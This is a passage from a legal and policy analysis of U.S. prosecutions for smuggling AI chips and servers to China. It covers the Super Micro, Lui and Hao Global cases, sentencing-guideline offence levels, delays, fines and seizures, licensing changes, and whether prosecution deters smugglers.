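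English's order for the Thai company failed. He had paid more than $20 million when the seller noticed that one of his associates, Stanley Yi Zheng, ran a company based in China. The seller also thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails. The chipmaker then tried to confirm who would use the processors in Thailand and could not. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. Prosecutors charged English, Zheng and Matthew Kelly in March 2026.

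Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, is accused of larger exports than any other small trader. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold to the Chinese government.

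The Super Micro defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, who managed the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the servers went from Taiwan to the buyer in Southeast Asia, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. When the manufacturer's compliance team came to inspect the servers in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed it non-working replicas. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, then moved them onto the replicas.

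Willy Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracies to break the export rules and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. On 8 December prosecutors charged another defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that some of the diversions were for the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

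### Prison terms

In the older cases, people imprisoned after a guilty plea received a median sentence of 24 months, and few received more than four years. There is not yet a firm sentence in an AI accelerator case to compare with these. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviewed five prosecutions and mentioned judgments but gave no prison terms.

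Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026. He faced up to ten years for smuggling and five for the export charge, but had agreed to cooperate and could receive less, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Willy Sun must also give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. It may therefore be hard to tell from their sentences what punishment the exports alone deserved, as it was with the owners of Manten.

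The size of these schemes could lead to longer prison terms, because judges can consider the value of the goods. Money-laundering charges, which the Florida defendants also face, fall under a separate guideline that can raise the offence level as the amount of money increases. But the starting offence level for AI accelerators may be much lower than it was for Shih's chips.

### Whether level 14 or level 26 applies

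Under the sentencing guideline applied to Shih, the starting level is 26 for evading "national security controls" and usually 14 otherwise. The Ninth Circuit approved level 26 for him partly because BIS had listed national security among its reasons for controlling his chips.

BIS controls AI accelerators under entries 3A090 and 4A090, which list regional stability and anti-terrorism as reasons for control, but not national security. No court appears to have published a ruling on how this affects the offence level.

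A defence lawyer could argue that the reasoning in *Shih* now supports level 14 for someone who exported an H100. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat national security and regional stability as separate reasons for control, each with its own section and its own column on the Commerce Country Chart. BIS has also long reported its regional stability controls to Congress as foreign policy controls. If the agency's published reasons could justify a higher level for Shih, they should also justify a lower one for the H100 exporter.

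Prosecutors can reply that the guideline does not mention BIS's reason codes. It refers to national security controls in general, and officials have consistently described the AI chip rules as such. When the Justice Department announced the Super Micro indictment, it said the rules reflected a formal determination that sending this hardware to China posed "an unacceptable risk to national security". The Ninth Circuit said in *Shih* that one control can serve both national security and foreign policy. The First Circuit's 1997 decision about computer equipment for Libya concerned a trade embargo, so the higher level does not seem to require a particular entry on the control list.

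The prosecutors' reading seems somewhat more likely to succeed, because BIS wrote these controls largely to slow China's development of military AI and weapons, which makes them national security controls in the ordinary sense. But the defence has a respectable argument. BIS chose the label "regional stability", and a court that relied on the agency's list of reasons to justify a long sentence in one case would have to explain why it was disregarding that list in the next.

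Some cases may avoid the question. In October 2023 BIS added paragraphs to several older entries for products that meet both those entries and the AI chip limits. If the entry for a server also lists national security, prosecutors could rely on that. The two sides can also agree on an offence level in a plea bargain, though the judge does not have to accept it. Lui's prosecution could produce an early ruling, since it is in the same federal district as Shih's, where the Ninth Circuit's decision is binding.

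The difference between base levels 14 and 26 is large even for someone who organised a scheme. A first offender who led at least five participants and pleaded guilty promptly would face a range of 18 to 24 months from level 14, or 70 to 87 months from level 26. For a minor participant who pleads guilty and qualifies for the first-offender reduction introduced in 2023, the range from level 14 could be 0 to 6 months. The expectation of two to four years therefore depends partly on starting at level 26, as most of the older defendants probably did.

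### Delays

In the older cases against individuals, the median time from the last export or attempt to the final outcome was about two years. The new cases seem to be moving at a similar pace. The dates for Lui's exports come from CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026).

| Case | Last export or attempt, as alleged or admitted | Charge or arrest | Latest stage |
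|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | May 2025 | By October 2025 | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | By November 2025 | November 2025 | One plea reported, December 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | April 2024 | March 2026 | Charged |
| Lui | 2024 | October 2026 | Charged |
| Super Micro | At least May 2025 | March 2026 | Willy Sun's sentencing set for September 2027 |

Hsu pleaded guilty five months after the last shipment. Willy Sun's sentencing comes more than two years after the $510 million in alleged diversions, and Liaw is not due in court until May 2027. Lui was arrested about two years after his last alleged export, so his case will probably take longer than the old median.

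A delay this long does more damage when the goods are AI accelerators. The microwave amplifiers in the older cases stayed useful for many years, and a Chinese institute that lost its supplier might still need the same part later. A company training AI models gets much of a processor's value in the first few years, before faster ones replace it. By the time a court sentences the exporter, the buyer may have finished most of the work it wanted the chips for.

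### Organisers abroad

Prosecutors have charged more senior people than in most of the older cases. Liaw was on the board of a large American manufacturer when agents arrested him. Willy Sun is a citizen of Taiwan and Zheng lived in Hong Kong, but agents found both of them in the United States. In the Cadence case, by contrast, no one appears to have been charged personally.

U.S. prosecutors still have limited reach over people who stay outside the country. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains a fugitive. Shao allegedly helped to finance and coordinate shipments linked to Megaspeed, according to International Business Times' *Smuggling of Nvidia Chips by Megaspeed Puts U.S. Export Controls Under New* (2026). None of the main cases has brought a final customer in China to trial.

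Foreign prosecutors may fill part of this gap. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reported. In the older cases, foreign governments mostly helped by arresting suspects and sending them to the United States, as Hungary did with the two executives from Beijing Starcreates. A trial in Taiwan can go ahead without the defendant reaching the United States. But prosecution abroad requires an offence under local law and a government willing to bring the case, and neither is likely in China.

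### Fines and seizures

The record suggests that large fines are realistic only against companies with assets in the United States. Dennis reported that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources". A heavy fine against it would have as little effect as the $15.5 million fine that the court imposed on Chitron's Massachusetts office.

Seizing goods and money works better against a shell company than fining it. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. That is about 120 times the amount seized from the men who tried to buy Lattice's chips. In the Super Micro case, two of Willy Sun's bank accounts are frozen. Seizing the processors also keeps them from the buyer, which a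 fine after delivery cannot do.

No large company has yet tested the other half of the expectation. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia, and they describe Super Micro's compliance team as a target of the deception. BIS could still examine the sales, because a company can commit a civil violation without knowing about the diversion. The maximum fine is twice the transaction's value, which would be about $1 billion for the $510 million in servers alone, more than three times Seagate's fine. BIS would also have to show that the manufacturer itself committed a violation, and it is unclear whether it could. A similar question about Cadence's subsidiary was left unresolved when Cadence settled.

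### Licensed sales of the same chips

On 8 December 2025, the day before the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, the Trump administration said it would relax the export rules for some of the same processors. In January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications for China case by case for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Its policy for more powerful chips remained stricter.

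This does not excuse anyone who exported an H200 without a licence, before or after the change. Sun Microsystems had to settle over a server that officials no longer thought worth controlling. A defendant may still argue to a judge that the export cannot have been very harmful if the government now approves similar ones. The prosecution can answer that a licence lets BIS choose the buyer and set conditions, and that a smuggler avoids both. In *Shih*, the Ninth Circuit also would not let sentencing judges reconsider which exports were sensitive.

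Licensed sales could shrink part of the illegal market. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 openly, with technical support, has less reason to pay a smuggler's premium. Organisations that BIS would refuse still need smugglers, and so does anyone who wants the newest models, such as the B300 servers in the Keelung indictment.

The policy also makes smuggled chips harder to recognise. When BIS was refusing licences, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was itself strong evidence of a violation. Now an investigator has to match the individual processor to a licence. The obvious way is to use serial numbers, but the Super Micro case shows how easily someone can move the stickers they are printed on.

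Some members of Congress want chips to report their location. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, cited the Florida case as a reason to require location verification, according to The Edge Singapore. Location verification would address a weakness inspectors faced in the 1990s, when they could visit a computer only with the Chinese government's cooperation. It would not reveal what the computer was doing or who was using it over the internet.

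The older cases offer little precedent for policing remote use of chips. A customer in China may be able to rent processors in a Malaysian data centre without any hardware entering China. The closest comparison is the deemed exports that Lattice disclosed, where no goods passed through customs and the evidence was in the company's files. BIS's November 2026 rule now covers some of these rental services, and enforcing it will probably depend on what cloud companies record about their customers.

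### Whether prosecutions deter smugglers

People who think enforcement is too weak can point first to the size of the trade. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. At an assumed $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely on news reports, market listings and other indirect evidence.

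Dennis calculated a total of about $974 million across four federal cases filed since November 2025. The total combines completed exports, attempts and bank transfers from several years, so it is only a rough guide. If the think tank's middle estimate is roughly right, prosecutors have charged a minority of the trade, though not a trivial share.

The number of officials is small by comparison. The same think tank noted that one BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, the region most of the alleged routes passed through. Courts nationwide sentenced only 18 people under the export-controls guideline in 2025, for all goods and destinations. Dennis also argued that BIS has far too little money for the job.

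The possible profits are high enough that a two-year prison term looks like a tolerable risk to some people. In a draft message that prosecutors quoted, Kelly described "millions of dollars in profits per order". Zheng told Kelly to remove the references to China, then reassured him that no one could use it as evidence if they only talked about it. A longer maximum sentence will not do much to deter someone who thinks this way, because they do not expect to be caught.

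The case for prosecution is that it makes smuggling slower, more expensive and more dependent on people who may talk. The Super Micro defendants allegedly needed a front company, forged records, a repacking operation and thousands of replica servers. These precautions cost money and created evidence, including the surveillance footage of the stickers. Prosecutors added Shao to the case two months after Willy Sun's plea. They have not said that information from Sun led to the charge, but cooperation from defendants is one of the main ways to reach the people above a broker.

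Regulators can also learn from prosecutions which routes to close. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Several of the indictments had described shipments through the first three countries. An exporter can no longer avoid applying to BIS simply by naming a customer in Kuala Lumpur, and a false statement in a licence application would be easier for prosecutors to prove.

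The exception for American buyers may become the next weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) described a CBS News investigation into US-based companies with Chinese owners. Some had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Such deals may be lawful, but Manten, GMC and Janford Realtor show that an American address proves little about the final customer.

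Super Micro's history gives some reason to doubt that a fine changes a company permanently. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer motherboards to Iran through Dubai. It paid a criminal fine of $150,000 and a civil penalty of $125,400 to BIS. Almost twenty years later, prosecutors accused one of its founders of directing a far larger scheme. This evidence is weak because the penalties were small, the goods and destination were different, and the company has not been charged in the new case. The company had also acquired a compliance team that went to inspect a customer's servers, the sort of change a settlement is supposed to encourage. If the allegations are true, its checks failed because a board member was helping the customer deceive the team.

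Lattice reported a suspicious buyer six years after its own fine, and sellers' checks stopped English's $170 million order before any agent made an arrest. That order was worth more than all the goods of known value in the older criminal cases combined. Suppliers' checks may therefore matter more than the length of prison terms, but they are uneven. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would appoint a compliance officer who would report to its chief executive and board.
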